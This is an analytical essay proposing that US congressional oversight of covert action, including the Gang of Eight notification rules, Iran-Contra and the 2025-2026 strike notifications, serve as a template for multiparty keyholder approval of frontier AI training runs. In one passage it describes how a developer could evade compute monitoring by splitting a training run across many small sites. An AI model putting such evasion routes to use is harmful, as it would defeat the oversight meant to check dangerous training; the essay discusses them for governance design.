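# Legislative oversight of classified executive decisions as a template for AI compute authorization

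## What compute keyholders would decide, and why some of it would be secret

Compute authorization is a proposed form of AI regulation under which the largest AI computations could run only after several outside parties had approved them. No public body holds that power today. If one did, it would sometimes have to act on information too dangerous to publish, and voters could not directly judge those decisions. Legislatures have faced a similar problem for decades, because intelligence agencies also make serious decisions based on secret information. The US Congress responded by letting a few people review that information on behalf of everyone else. It has two intelligence committees, staff with security clearances, and a rule that lets the president tell only eight congressional leaders (the "Gang of Eight") about the most sensitive operations. How much of this system could apply to AI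 depends on what the approving parties would decide and what information they would need.

### Why control of chips could control frontier AI

"Compute" means both the specialized chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI models and the amount of calculation these perform. A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Thousands of chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to improve its performance. Training uses more compute than any other stage of development.

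*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating AI through compute. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, so governments have difficulty restricting them. Chips are physical, and a large cluster of them draws a great deal of power. A supplier can refuse a customer access to the cluster, and a regulator can measure how much calculation it does. Very few companies can make the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories worldwide making chips of the relevant generations in 2023.

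Sastry and colleagues admit a gap in this argument. Some specialized models reach a high level with far less compute than a general one, and they give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Keyholders would therefore govern the most capable general models but could miss a dangerous narrow one. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, so a threshold that covers a frontier training run this year would miss an equally capable model some years later.

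### Signatures, votes and vetoes

Multiparty control is an arrangement in which chips run a job only after a set number of keyholders have signed for it. A keyholder is a person or body whose approval the hardware itself requires before a large computation can start or continue. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think that only extreme scenarios might justify it. For a domestic version they suggest government regulators, independent auditors or an international body as keyholders. A run would go roughly like this:

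1. The developer describes the planned run to every keyholder.
2. Each keyholder votes. A yes vote is a digital signature, a short code that the keyholder computes from the job with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, but only the keyholder could have made it.
3. The developer submits the job and its signatures to the chips. Their modified hardware and software check the signatures and begin processing only if the full set is there.
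4. A keyholder who objects withholds the signature. That is the veto.

In this version every party must sign, so every party has a veto. Ansari also describes a variant from Petrie and colleagues in which a majority of a fixed group of governments could be enough. If *k* of *n* keyholders must sign, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block a run. With five keyholders and a unanimity rule, a single keyholder can block a run by refusing or by never answering. If only three of the five must sign, blocking takes three refusals, but any three keyholders can start a run that the other two consider reckless.

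The signature check shows only that the keyholders approved this particular job, not that the job is safe or that the developer described it honestly. Sastry and colleagues compare the scheme to permissive action links, the locks that keep a nuclear weapon unusable until more than one authorized person has acted. The mechanisms seem comparable, but people who unlock a weapon confirm that an order is genuine, whereas compute keyholders would need evidence to decide whether a job should run at all. Stopping a run halfway would also take more than a start signature, most likely a chip license that expires unless someone renews it, which Sastry and colleagues discuss as a separate proposal.

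They acknowledge that the arrangement spreads power out, since no single developer or official can launch a risky run alone, but also gives enormous power to each party that can veto a technical advance. They point to earlier cases in which well-meant vetoes blocked useful projects, including progress toward the goals the vetoes were meant to serve. They also expect powerful actors, including corporations, to try to turn state control of compute to their own ends. This creates a risk of capture, in which overseers come to serve the interests of the body they are meant to check, so the keyholders would need oversight themselves.

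### The hardware in 2026

Very little of this exists. Ansari rates multiparty control "speculative", the lowest rating on a four-step scale that starts at "currently deployable". Nobody has built a prototype or settled how to store the keys, what happens when a signatory stops responding, who chooses the signatories, or how much delay the approvals would add.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already leaves the factory with secret keys fused into it and can produce a signed report on the software it is running. Keyholders would need these features to work across the hundreds or thousands of chips in a frontier run, which they do not yet do. A more ambitious design, the flexHEG, puts a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure beside the AI chip to enforce rules on it. *Can hardware save us from software*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, reports a successful demonstration of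 an early prototype in November 2024 but says the device is not ready for deployment. Counting and limiting calculation on the chip is a simpler task. Ansari cites an estimate that this feature would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and then 4 more years to reach enough of the world's chips. The total is at least five and a half years from the start of development, and no chipmaker has announced a start.

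The closest legislation, the Chip Security Act, is narrower. It would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips, to stop smuggling to China. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent the bill needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The House committee text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) applies to chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, so it would not cover American data centers. Verifying a chip's location also doesn't show what it is computing or who approved the computation.

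In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's own people had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account. Students of oversight call this information asymmetry, in which the overseen body knows more than its overseers and controls much of what they can learn. It arose here even though the dispute concerned a fairly simple feature and involved no classified material.

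Developers might also try to bypass the keyholders. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concluded from a simulation that a determined developer could spread a large training run over many sites, each too small to trigger monitoring, though the simulation extrapolates far beyond any distributed run so far. Rahman suggests mostly conventional remedies, such as chip registries, inspections and whistleblower protection. Requiring a signature on every advanced chip would be harder to evade than requiring one only for large clusters, but it would also require the keyholders to approve far more ordinary computing.

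### What would be in the file

Sastry and colleagues note that keyholders must learn the relevant features of a run to make an informed decision, and that some of those features are sensitive because they involve individuals' privacy or companies' secrets. A keyholder worried about catastrophic misuse would also want to see material that is itself dangerous. No agency has sorted such information in practice, so the sorting below is design analysis.

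| Information | Example | Effect of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Four of five keyholders approved a run | Usually slight; it could move share prices or alert a rival state |
| The reasons | An earlier model gave too much help with pathogens | Slight in general terms, serious once the reason points to a specific weakness |
| Test results | Overall scores; a list of the harmful tasks a model completed | Slight for overall scores; the list could guide an attacker |
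| Hazardous methods | Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards; working instructions that it produced | Direct help to someone planning harm |
| Company secrets | Amount of compute, training data, algorithms | Mainly a commercial loss, sometimes a gain for a rival state |

Hazardous AI information is information about a model or its tests that would help someone cause serious harm if it became public. Nearly all the methods qualify, as do the more specific reasons and results. The difficult cases involve the reasons. If keyholders refused a run because a smaller model had found a way into one type of industrial control system, publishing that reason would tell attackers where to look. An agency can answer a freedom-of-information request for such a document with a Glomar response, which refuses to confirm or deny that the document exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity*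 (2005) defends this practice on the condition that the public has debated the permitted grounds for secrecy and that someone checks how officials apply them.

Before a training run starts, there is no model to test, so keyholders would be reviewing results from earlier or smaller models and someone's forecast based on them. Forecasts are easy to slant, and a keyholder who saw only the summary would have trouble noticing.

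Sastry and colleagues observe that AI developers increasingly withhold even the amount of compute behind a model, and that some details are open only to a select group of employees. Disclosure would help competitors, and it would help rival governments estimate what a copy would cost. Because the commercial and security reasons for secrecy overlap, companies have a strong incentive to present commercial reasons as security reasons. A partial solution is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, but Ansari reports a judgment in the technical literature that such proofs are too inefficient at the scale of a training run.

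Any row of the table can also include material that is merely embarrassing, such as evidence that an auditor skipped a test or a minister pressured a regulator. The study *Democratic Constraints on Secrecy* distinguishes secrets that a legitimate policy needs from information that officials hide because it would embarrass or incriminate them, but the two look the same from outside.

Intelligence agencies defend secrecy by pointing to their "sources and methods." Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, replies that the need for secrecy shrinks when a method is already widely known, and that a method deserves no more protection than the information it yields is worth. Much the same could apply to AI tests. If a technique for defeating safeguards is already all over the internet, there is little reason to keep records of it secret.

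### Classification, clearance and need to know

Governments already have a system for restricting dangerous information. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets US officials classify information as "confidential" if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, "secret" if they expect serious damage, and "top secret" if they expect exceptionally grave damage. The order forbids them to classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. But the officials who apply these rules are often the ones whom disclosure would embarrass.

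To read classified material, a person ordinarily must sign a nondisclosure agreement and hold a security clearance, which means that officials found them trustworthy enough after a background investigation. They must also have a "need to know," meaning that an official has determined that they require the specific information for an authorized government task. An independent auditor with a top secret clearance could therefore hold a key to a training run and still have no right to see a crucial test report, if the agency holding the report thought a summary was enough.

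The order also covers only information that the government owns, controls or has commissioned. It doesn't cover a company's own test results unless the government acquires ownership or control of them. A keyholder scheme would need a separate rule for hazardous information that originates on a private server, and probably another for trade secrets, which the order was not meant to protect.

### Patrols and alarms

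In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for a legislature to supervise an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for violations on their own initiative by inspecting a sample of the agency's work through hearings, audits and field visits. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions and complain, and they step in when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers alarms, because patrols take up time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong, while answering a complaint wins a constituent's gratitude. They concluded that critics had mostly mistaken this reliance on alarms for neglect of oversight.

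Fire-alarm oversight depends on an outsider who notices a harm, traces it to the agency and has enough evidence to persuade a legislator, and secrecy interferes at each point. A developer whose run the keyholders refused would still know about the refusal and would presumably complain loudly. But if the keyholders approved a run too easily, the developer would be content and the people at risk would not know that there had been a decision. Alarms would therefore draw attention to excessive caution but miss excessive leniency, which is the more dangerous mistake and also the one that a captured keyholder would make. Legislators would have to rely mostly on patrols, the kind of oversight they find least rewarding.

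### Who may keep the secrets

*On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (Sagar, 2007) explains why the usual democratic remedies fail when decisions are secret. Voters cannot punish a decision they have never heard of. Public debate also fails when an official can answer every critic by citing evidence that nobody else may see. Officials can also plead necessity, as Polish leaders did when they assisted the secret American program for transferring and detaining terrorism suspects (Blog of the APA, 2026). Those leaders may have been sincere, but citizens could not hold them to account for something the public did not know about.

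In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that the conflict over secrecy arises within democracy itself. Accountability requires publicity, yet some policies that citizens might well endorse would fail if officials had to explain them in public. Citizens cannot judge the secrets themselves, but they can decide openly who may keep secrets, of what kind and under what rules. Thompson called this "second order publicity about first order secrecy" (quoted in Mokrosinska, *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, 2018). He and Amy Gutmann turned the idea into a test. Officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding details, and citizens must be able to approve the policy beforehand and review the details afterward.

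A keyholder scheme could plausibly pass. A public statute could name the keyholders, fix the number of signatures, list the grounds for withholding a reason and set a date for releasing the file. The existence of the training runs would hardly need hiding, since large data centers are conspicuous.

Sagar doubts that the test restrains anyone. The executive estimates the harm that an explanation would do, so the public has to rely on the party it suspects for the evidence. He cites the US intelligence budget, whose total officials had refused to release for decades. William Colby, a former Director of Central Intelligence, had told Congress that publishing a single figure would soon lead to a description of the agencies' activities. His forecast was tested only after a 2007 law required the government to publish the total each year. The government has done so, and the official breakdown has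 stayed classified. Colby's forecast therefore looks too pessimistic, which is some reason to discount similar forecasts from keyholders.

Citizens could also delegate the inspection of secrets to judges and legislators, which Sagar calls mediation. He considers this compatible with democratic principle but is less sure that it works, since the executive still runs the security apparatus from day to day. Legislators can examine a secret decision only if someone tells them about it.

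## Who must be told: the intelligence committees and the Gang of Eight

Sections 3091 to 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code make the president responsible for telling legislators about secret operations. The rules are strictest for covert action, which is US government activity to influence conditions abroad in which the government means to hide its role. Congress wrote most of these rules between 1974 and 2010, usually after learning that a president had kept something from it. They require the president to notify legislators of a decision, but do not by themselves give legislators the power to stop it. Senator Howard Baker had Congress state this limit explicitly in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013).

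### One covert action, step by step

Suppose a president today wanted the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to arm a foreign resistance movement in secret, as President Carter did in Afghanistan in January 1980. The CIA hid the American role then by acquiring Soviet weapons through countries such as China and Egypt and moving them through Pakistan, according to *Oversight of Covert Action*, a chapter of a history that the agency published. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (section 3093), a similar operation would now go like this:

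1. The president signs a finding, a written decision that the operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. It names each agency with a significant part and states whether any outside party, such as the neighboring government, will help. In an emergency the president may decide first, but someone must record the decision at the time and put it into a written finding within 48 hours.
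2. The president reports the finding in writing to both intelligence committees, as soon as possible after approving it and before the operation starts. The chair of each committee gets a signed copy.
3. While the operation runs, the agencies keep both committees "fully and currently informed," including about significant failures. They also hand over material that either committee requests, including the legal basis for the operation.
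4. The president notifies the committees in writing of any significant change. If the CIA wanted to add antiaircraft missiles to the shipments, the president would have to weigh the risk to life, the cost and the diplomatic damage from exposure in deciding whether the change was significant.

A finding cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or any statute, or approve an action that has already happened. Since 2014, the president has also had to prepare a written plan for responding if an operation becomes public.

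The duty to inform applies only so far as it is consistent with "due regard" for protecting intelligence sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters." But section 3091, reproduced in FindLaw's *General congressional oversight provisions*, denies agencies any authority to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would itself be an unauthorized disclosure. The two provisions are awkward to reconcile. An agency apparently can't treat the committees as unauthorized recipients, but it can argue that a particular detail is too sensitive to share.

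Section 3094 bars agencies from spending money on a covert action until the president has issued the finding. They may then spend whether or not Congress has been told, although a separate rule makes the CIA notify committees before it draws on its contingency reserve, which usually pays for new operations. A compute scheme could easily reproduce this gap. Chips that checked keyholders' signatures would enforce approval, but notification would still depend on the keyholders' good faith.

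### Eight people, or four

The president may tell fewer people when this is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States." The finding then goes to the Gang of Eight: the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and ranking member of each intelligence committee. (The ranking member is the most senior member from the minority party, called the vice chair on the Senate committee.) The president may add other congressional leaders.

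This notice must still come before the operation starts, and it must include written reasons for limiting who is told. The other members of both committees learn that a restricted finding exists and get a general description of it. Within 180 days the president must either give all committee members access to the finding or send the eight a new statement of reasons. A new statement starts another 180-day period, and the statute doesn't limit the number of renewals.

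If a president tells nobody in advance, section 3093 requires the president to "fully inform" the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and to explain the delay. The Congressional Research Service reads this to mean that a president who does not notify the Gang of Eight beforehand must afterward inform both full committees, not just their leaders.

Agencies also brief a smaller group, the Gang of Four, made up of only the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. No statute or committee rule provides for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2013), these briefings mainly cover sensitive programs that collect intelligence, which are not covert actions. Section 3092 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, requires agencies to inform the committees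 of such programs, subject to the same "due regard" qualification. It has no equivalent of the Gang of Eight exception, which requires written reasons and a 180-day review. Some critics therefore consider the practice unlawful. Others have defended it, including Leon Panetta, who told senators before he became CIA director that it could be prudent when disclosure would put lives at risk.

| Form of notice | Who hears | When | What the executive must put in writing |
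|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary covert action | All members of both committees | Before the start | The finding |
| Gang of Eight | Eight leaders; other committee members get a general description | Before the start | The finding and the reasons for the small circle |
| Late notice | Both committees | "In a timely fashion" | The finding; the law also requires reasons for the delay |
| Gang of Four | Four committee leaders | No separate deadline | No separate requirement; briefings are generally oral |

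### The failures behind the rules

Before 1974 a president could start a covert action without signing anything. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry of 1975 and 1976, counted more than 900 major CIA projects and several thousand smaller ones since 1961. Three-quarters of them had never received any review outside the agency. The committee also examined plots to kill Fidel Castro and Patrice Lumumba, the Congolese leader. The CIA believed it was following the wishes of "the highest levels of the US government," but the committee found no documents showing that President Eisenhower or President Kennedy had specifically authorized an assassination.

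The Hughes-Ryan amendment of December 1974 made the president take responsibility for covert actions by barring the CIA from spending money on one until the president had certified that it was essential to national security. The relevant committees of Congress also had to receive a description in a "timely fashion." Today in Civil Liberties History's *Hughes-Ryan Amendment Limits CIA Covert Actions* traces the law to disgust with the Vietnam War and fear that a covert action might draw the country into another war.

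Neither Congress nor the CIA liked the result. The law entitled six committees to notice, and the two new intelligence committees soon brought the number to eight. A former staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recalled that briefings were oral and often cursory, and were given to a chair, a ranking member and one or two aides, who could tell nobody else. "We were 'established eunuchs,'" he said. The CIA's deputy director, Frank Carlucci, complained to the House intelligence committee in 1978 that the law had left the agency's capacity for covert action "moribund." The two intelligence committees then accepted broad findings for routine, low-risk work but still required specific findings for high-risk operations.

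In January 1980 a CIA team posing as a film crew got six American embassy employees out of Tehran. In April a larger mission to free the hostages held there failed in the Iranian desert. President Carter told no committee about either operation until it was over, although the Hughes-Ryan Amendment applied to both. Most members of the intelligence committees said they understood, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, did not. He proposed that presidents in future tell a smaller group, "so at least somebody in the oversight mechanism" would know.

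Later that year Congress reduced the number of committees with a right to notice from eight to two and created the Gang of Eight option. The option was therefore meant to address cases in which Congress was told nothing, and its sponsors expected the full committees to be told eventually. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill, told the Senate that the eight leaders would decide when to inform their colleagues, under procedures that the committees would write. More than thirty years later, the Congressional Research Service found no sign of such procedures in the committees' rules.

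### The Iran arms sales

The new law failed within five years. In August 1985 President Reagan approved an Israeli request to sell American-made antitank missiles to Iran, hoping to free Americans held by pro-Iranian groups in Lebanon. In November the CIA helped transport a second shipment without a finding. John McMahon, the agency's deputy director, learned of the flight afterward and insisted on a finding.

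Reagan signed that finding on December 5. It approved the shipment retroactively and directed that the committees not be told, because he feared that members would object and that a leak would endanger further releases. On January 17, 1986, he signed another finding, for future sales, with a similar instruction. The 1980 act let him notify either the full committees or the eight leaders, but he told neither group.

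According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), William Casey, Director of Central Intelligence, signed an agreement with leaders of the Senate committee in 1986, reportedly several months after the January finding. He promised them prior notice whenever an ongoing covert action was about to supply significant military equipment for the first time.

Congress learned of the sales from the press, after the Lebanese newspaper *Al-Shiraa* reported them on November 3, 1986. Reagan briefed congressional leaders on November 12, almost ten months after the January finding, and Casey appeared before both committees on November 21. Attorney General Edwin Meese later testified that he had taken the order to mean that Congress would be told once the hostages were free, but the finding set no such end point. Investigators also discovered that the staff of the National Security Council, which serves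 the president, had used proceeds from the sales to supply the contras, Nicaraguan rebels to whom Congress had cut off military aid. Neither committee could have asked about the money, because neither knew of the sales.

A joint congressional investigation interviewed 500 witnesses and published a 690-page report. Reagan fired the two officials mainly responsible, and the Senate committee began reviewing every covert action program quarterly. Congress rewrote the statute in 1991. According to Conner's *Intelligence Oversight*, the changes included the first statutory definition of covert action, a requirement that findings be in writing, and the repeal of Hughes-Ryan.

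Several of the 1991 provisions seem to respond to specific failures in the Iran-Contra affair. The ban on retroactive findings would have ruled out the finding of December 1985. The rule that a finding must name every participating government "entity" seems broad enough to include the National Security Council staff, and the rule on third parties would cover Israel and the private arms brokers.

Congress had less success with the deadline. A House inquiry, the Pike Committee, had recommended notice within 48 hours in 1976, and the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action* describes later attempts to require prior or 48-hour notice, which presidents resisted. In 1991 the legislators who negotiated the final bill insisted that "timely" meant "within a few days." President George H. W. Bush replied that when he did not give prior notice, he expected to give it within a few days, but that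 he might rely on his constitutional authority to wait longer. The statute still sets no specific time limit. This omission matters for anyone drafting a similar rule for keyholders, because a president could probably defend a delay of three weeks, although a ten-month silence is plainly late.

### The argument over a small circle

Supporters of the exception argue that it protects the most dangerous operations while keeping Congress involved. The members who are notified can take their concerns directly to the president. Supporters could add that without it, the president might well give Congress no notice at all, as in 1980. Their argument also depends heavily on the fear of leaks.

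Jane Harman, then the ranking Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued against restricted briefings in a 2006 letter to President George W. Bush about warrantless surveillance. She wrote that members who receive such a briefing "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. Other critics contend that presidents have overused the exception and that officials told the eight too little for them to conduct real oversight.

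The negotiators of the 1991 act wanted to limit notice to the Gang of Eight only in rare cases, for covert actions of "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life," and they expected the executive branch to restrict knowledge among its own officials just as tightly. These expectations appeared in an explanatory report but not in the statute. They are still a sensible test, because if hundreds of officials already know a secret, it is hard to believe that telling more than eight legislators would endanger it.

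Telling only the Gang of Eight is also much easier to justify for a two-day rescue than for a program that runs for years. As a program continues, surprise becomes less necessary, and the eight members have more to understand without help.

In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to abolish the Gang of Eight exception. Its bill would have let each committee write its own procedures for restricted notices, so the committees, not the president, would decide who was told. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2009) supported passing an intelligence bill in principle but warned that President Obama's senior advisers would recommend a veto if this provision survived. House leaders had scheduled the bill for July 9, the day after the statement, but pulled it, according to a bulletin from the Republican Study Committee (2010), a group of conservative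 House members. The House passed an amended bill 235 to 168 in February 2010, as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 3611* (2010) records.

The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* suggested at the time that the amendment might not be necessary. The Congressional Research Service had found that arguably no statute stopped the leaders from sharing restricted information with their own committees. Leaders had occasionally done so, but most reportedly kept what they heard to themselves. Representative Silvestre Reyes, who chaired the House committee, complained that the administration and the agencies "called the shots."

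According to a floor statement in the Congressional Record (2010), Speaker Nancy Pelosi, the Senate and the administration reached a compromise in September 2010. The president kept the power to limit notification to a small group of members. In return, Congress got a general description for every committee member, written reasons for the limit and a 180-day review. The president must also record which members received a finding and when.

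The general description may be the most useful of these. It applies Gutmann and Thompson's test on a small scale, since the president may hide the details from most of the committee but must let them know that details are being withheld. A member who knows that a restricted finding exists can at least press the leaders about it. It is much harder to establish whether presidents have generally followed the rules. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service could not say whether they had limited the exception to highly sensitive covert actions, or whether the eight had ever decided to inform their committees.

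### Military operations have other rules

The disputes of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern military attacks, and the definition of covert action excludes "traditional military activities." A military commander directs these activities before or during hostilities, and the government acknowledges its role in the overall operation or intends to. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains that the armed services and appropriations committees oversee them and that prior notice is not typical for sensitive activities in support of a larger operation. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and to report in writing within 48 hours if there is no declaration of war. It doesn't mention the Gang of Eight, and presidents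 who tell the eight about an airstrike do so by custom.

Which rules apply therefore depends heavily on how the government labels an operation. The Pentagon can carry out part of an acknowledged campaign in secret without a finding, while the CIA would need one for a similar act if the government meant to deny its role. The same report notes that Congress has worried about the military's overuse of the label "operational preparation of the environment," which covers secret work ahead of a possible mission and can keep the intelligence committees out. Keyholders would face a similar problem. If a law required notice of every frontier training run, but developers or keyholders could decide that a job was an extension of an earlier run, some important decisions would probably never reach a legislator.

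On June 21, 2025, President Trump ordered strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites. House Speaker Mike Johnson knew beforehand, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats on intelligence committees not briefed before Trump ordered Iran strikes*. The article, citing CNN, says Rick Crawford and Tom Cotton, the Republican chairs of the two intelligence committees, also knew. The top Democrats on those committees, Jim Himes in the House and Mark Warner in the Senate, did not. "I learned about this strike last night on Twitter," Himes told CNN in an interview quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Hakeem Jeffries says 'Gang of Eight' has yet to be briefed*.

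The White House denied that it had ignored Democrats. According to NewsNation's *White House says it tried reaching Dem leaders before Iran strike*, the press secretary said that officials had called Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer before the strike and could not reach House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries until later, but her account left out Warner and Himes. In a report carried by KEYT, a California television station, another White House official described the calls as a "courtesy heads-up", suggesting that the White House did not consider them an obligation. PolitiFact's *Did Trump violate War Powers Act by bombing Iran* described the uneven notice as a break with longstanding precedent. It would be harder to call it a breach of section 3093, since Trump announced the attack himself and the military carried it out. The administration scheduled briefings for both chambers for the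 following Tuesday.

**Venezuela, January 2026**

The legal position here was more complicated. In October 2025 Trump had authorized covert CIA operations in Venezuela, while the military was attacking boats that the administration accused of carrying drugs. Himes and Warner wrote to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard that they had received "virtually no information" about the spy agencies' role in the boat strikes. They called this a clear violation of the duty to keep the committees informed, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Democrats demand details of spy agencies' role in boat strikes*. Intelligence support for a military strike is not necessarily covert action, but section 3092 would still cover it. Trump also said in October that he would tell Congress before any operation on land.

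He later changed his mind, saying lawmakers might leak. On January 3 US forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Multiple sources told ABC News that none of the eight received a briefing beforehand, and one source said the Pentagon notified congressional staff only after the operation had begun (ABC News' *Republicans largely back Trump on Venezuela action, Democrats decry it as unjustified*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said advance notice could have endangered the mission and the troops.

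Cotton argued instead that the raid was an arrest under a criminal indictment, and that the executive need not notify Congress of every arrest. His argument would exempt the raid from the usual rules on notifying Congress, including his own committee. Any covert operations the CIA ran alongside the raid would still have required their own finding and notice. Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight on January 5. A Senate resolution to pull back from Venezuela won enough Republican votes to advance, then failed when some of those Republicans changed sides.

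Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, Reuters reported that Gabbard's office had also twice briefly stopped sending routine intelligence reports to Congress, after the June 2025 strikes and again after Maduro's capture (relayed in 1news.az's *U.S. intelligence agencies have reduced the sharing of intelligence with Congress*). Her team had accused lawmakers of leaking to the press. Such a gap can do more harm than one missed phone call, because members use those reports to judge what officials tell them in briefings.

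**The 2026 Iran war.** The administration followed custom much more closely this time. Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight for an hour on February 24. Before the United States and Israel attacked on February 28, he called all eight members and reached seven, according to a US official cited in *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (Gringlas, 2026). Warner's spokesperson confirmed that Warner had been told the night before the attack. The armed services committees, which have formal responsibility for military operations, were told only after it had started.

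Congress kept arguing over the war after the notifications. Himes said everything he had heard before and after the strikes confirmed that this was "a war of choice," and members of both parties pressed ahead with resolutions to limit it. Warner told reporters that Congress had been "totally" irrelevant so far "because we've not used our power" (NOTUS's *Rapid U.S. military operation in Iran hasn't sparked quick response by Congress*). He had received his call from Rubio, so his complaint was about what Congress did with the information.

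### Four from each party

The Gang of Eight has four members from each party, whichever party controls Congress, because the statute selects them by office and pairs each majority leader or chair with a counterpart from the minority. Mint's *What is the Gang of Eight?* lists the members in early 2026 as the Republicans Johnson, Crawford, Cotton and Senate Majority Leader John Thune, and the Democrats Jeffries, Schumer, Himes and Warner. For covert actions, this balance is a real protection because the president cannot lawfully inform only allies.

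The president must send the notice and also keeps the record of which members received it. Section 3093 guarantees a signed copy of the finding only to the two committee chairs, who in 2025 and 2026 both belonged to the president's party. It sets no penalty for leaving someone out. In June 2025, Himes and Warner learned they had been left out because Trump announced the strikes that night. If he had kept the operation secret, they would have had no obvious way to find out.

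## What committee members can do after a secret briefing

A legislator who hears about a covert action in time still cannot forbid it. Section 3091 of the U.S. Code does not make the committees' approval "a condition precedent" to any significant intelligence activity. The phrase predates Senator Baker's 1980 provision. The Senate used it in 1976 in Resolution 400, which created its intelligence committee and appears in full in the *Standing Orders of the Senate*. Members who object have to use indirect powers, most of which require telling more people.

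| Power | Who can use it | Time needed | Can briefed leaders use it without telling others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private objection | Any briefed member | Hours or days | Yes |
| Budget cut or condition | Both chambers, usually with the president's signature | Months | No, the committees must know |
| Subpoena | A majority of the Senate committee | Days to issue, months to enforce | No |
| Delaying a nomination | One senator, informally | Weeks or months | Yes, if a post is vacant |
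| Closed session | Two senators, or a majority of the House | The same day | No, the whole chamber hears |
| Official disclosure | A committee majority, then possibly the full chamber | Up to a month or more | No |
| Reading the secret aloud in Congress | Any member | Minutes | No, everyone hears |

### Objecting in private

L. Britt Snider, a former CIA inspector general whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, gave several reasons why a president might listen to a private objection. An operation that lasts more than a year needs the committees' support for its funding. If it fails or becomes public, the president will want to have had Congress's backing. Members are also likely to predict the public's reaction better than the president's advisers can.

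The best example is from 2004, when the Bush administration sent Congress a secret plan to help favored candidates in Iraq's coming election. *Time* reported that Nancy Pelosi, then House minority leader and a member of the Gang of Eight, had strong words with the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, and an official hinted that the administration had scaled the plan back. In 1983, according to press reports, the Reagan administration dropped a plan to overthrow the military ruler of Suriname after both intelligence committees objected. Reagan later hid the Iran arms sales from Congress partly because members would probably object, which also suggests that objections matter.

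But a president who is determined to go ahead can ignore the member's advice. A private objection also has little value once an operation is under way, and a raid can be over in hours.

### The secret budget

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Legislative Oversight of Intelligence Activities* (1994), a guide for foreign parliaments, calls control over budgets key to the effectiveness of the American system. For fiscal year 2024, Congress appropriated $76.5 billion for the national intelligence program and $29.8 billion for military intelligence. Resolution 400 provides for up to 15 voting members on the Senate committee, though it has at times had 17, and the House committee has grown from 19 members in 1994 to about 25. These members, who all have other work, each have an average of more than $2.5 billion a year to oversee.

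Each year the two committees write a bill that authorizes intelligence spending, and the appropriations committees provide the money. Most of the detail is in a classified annex. The Senate committee's *Rules of Procedure of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2025) allows members to show the annex only to the executive branch, the House committee and Senate appropriators, unless the chair and vice chair agree to a wider audience. Congress can use the annual bills to cut a program, cap its spending or attach conditions to the money. The president can veto the bills. According to Conner, George H. W. Bush was the first to veto an intelligence authorization bill, in 1990, over reforms to covert action.

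The eight leaders cannot cut a budget alone. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress generally has to refill the CIA's contingency reserve for new operations every year. The leaders could urge their committees not to refill it, but they would first have to tell the committees about the operation. A budget cut also cannot stop an operation that ends before the next budget.

Congress first used this power to end a covert operation in Angola, where the CIA was arming factions in a civil war. The Senate debated the operation in closed session on December 17 and 18, 1975, and voted the next day to cut off its funding. The House agreed in January.

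### The Boland amendments

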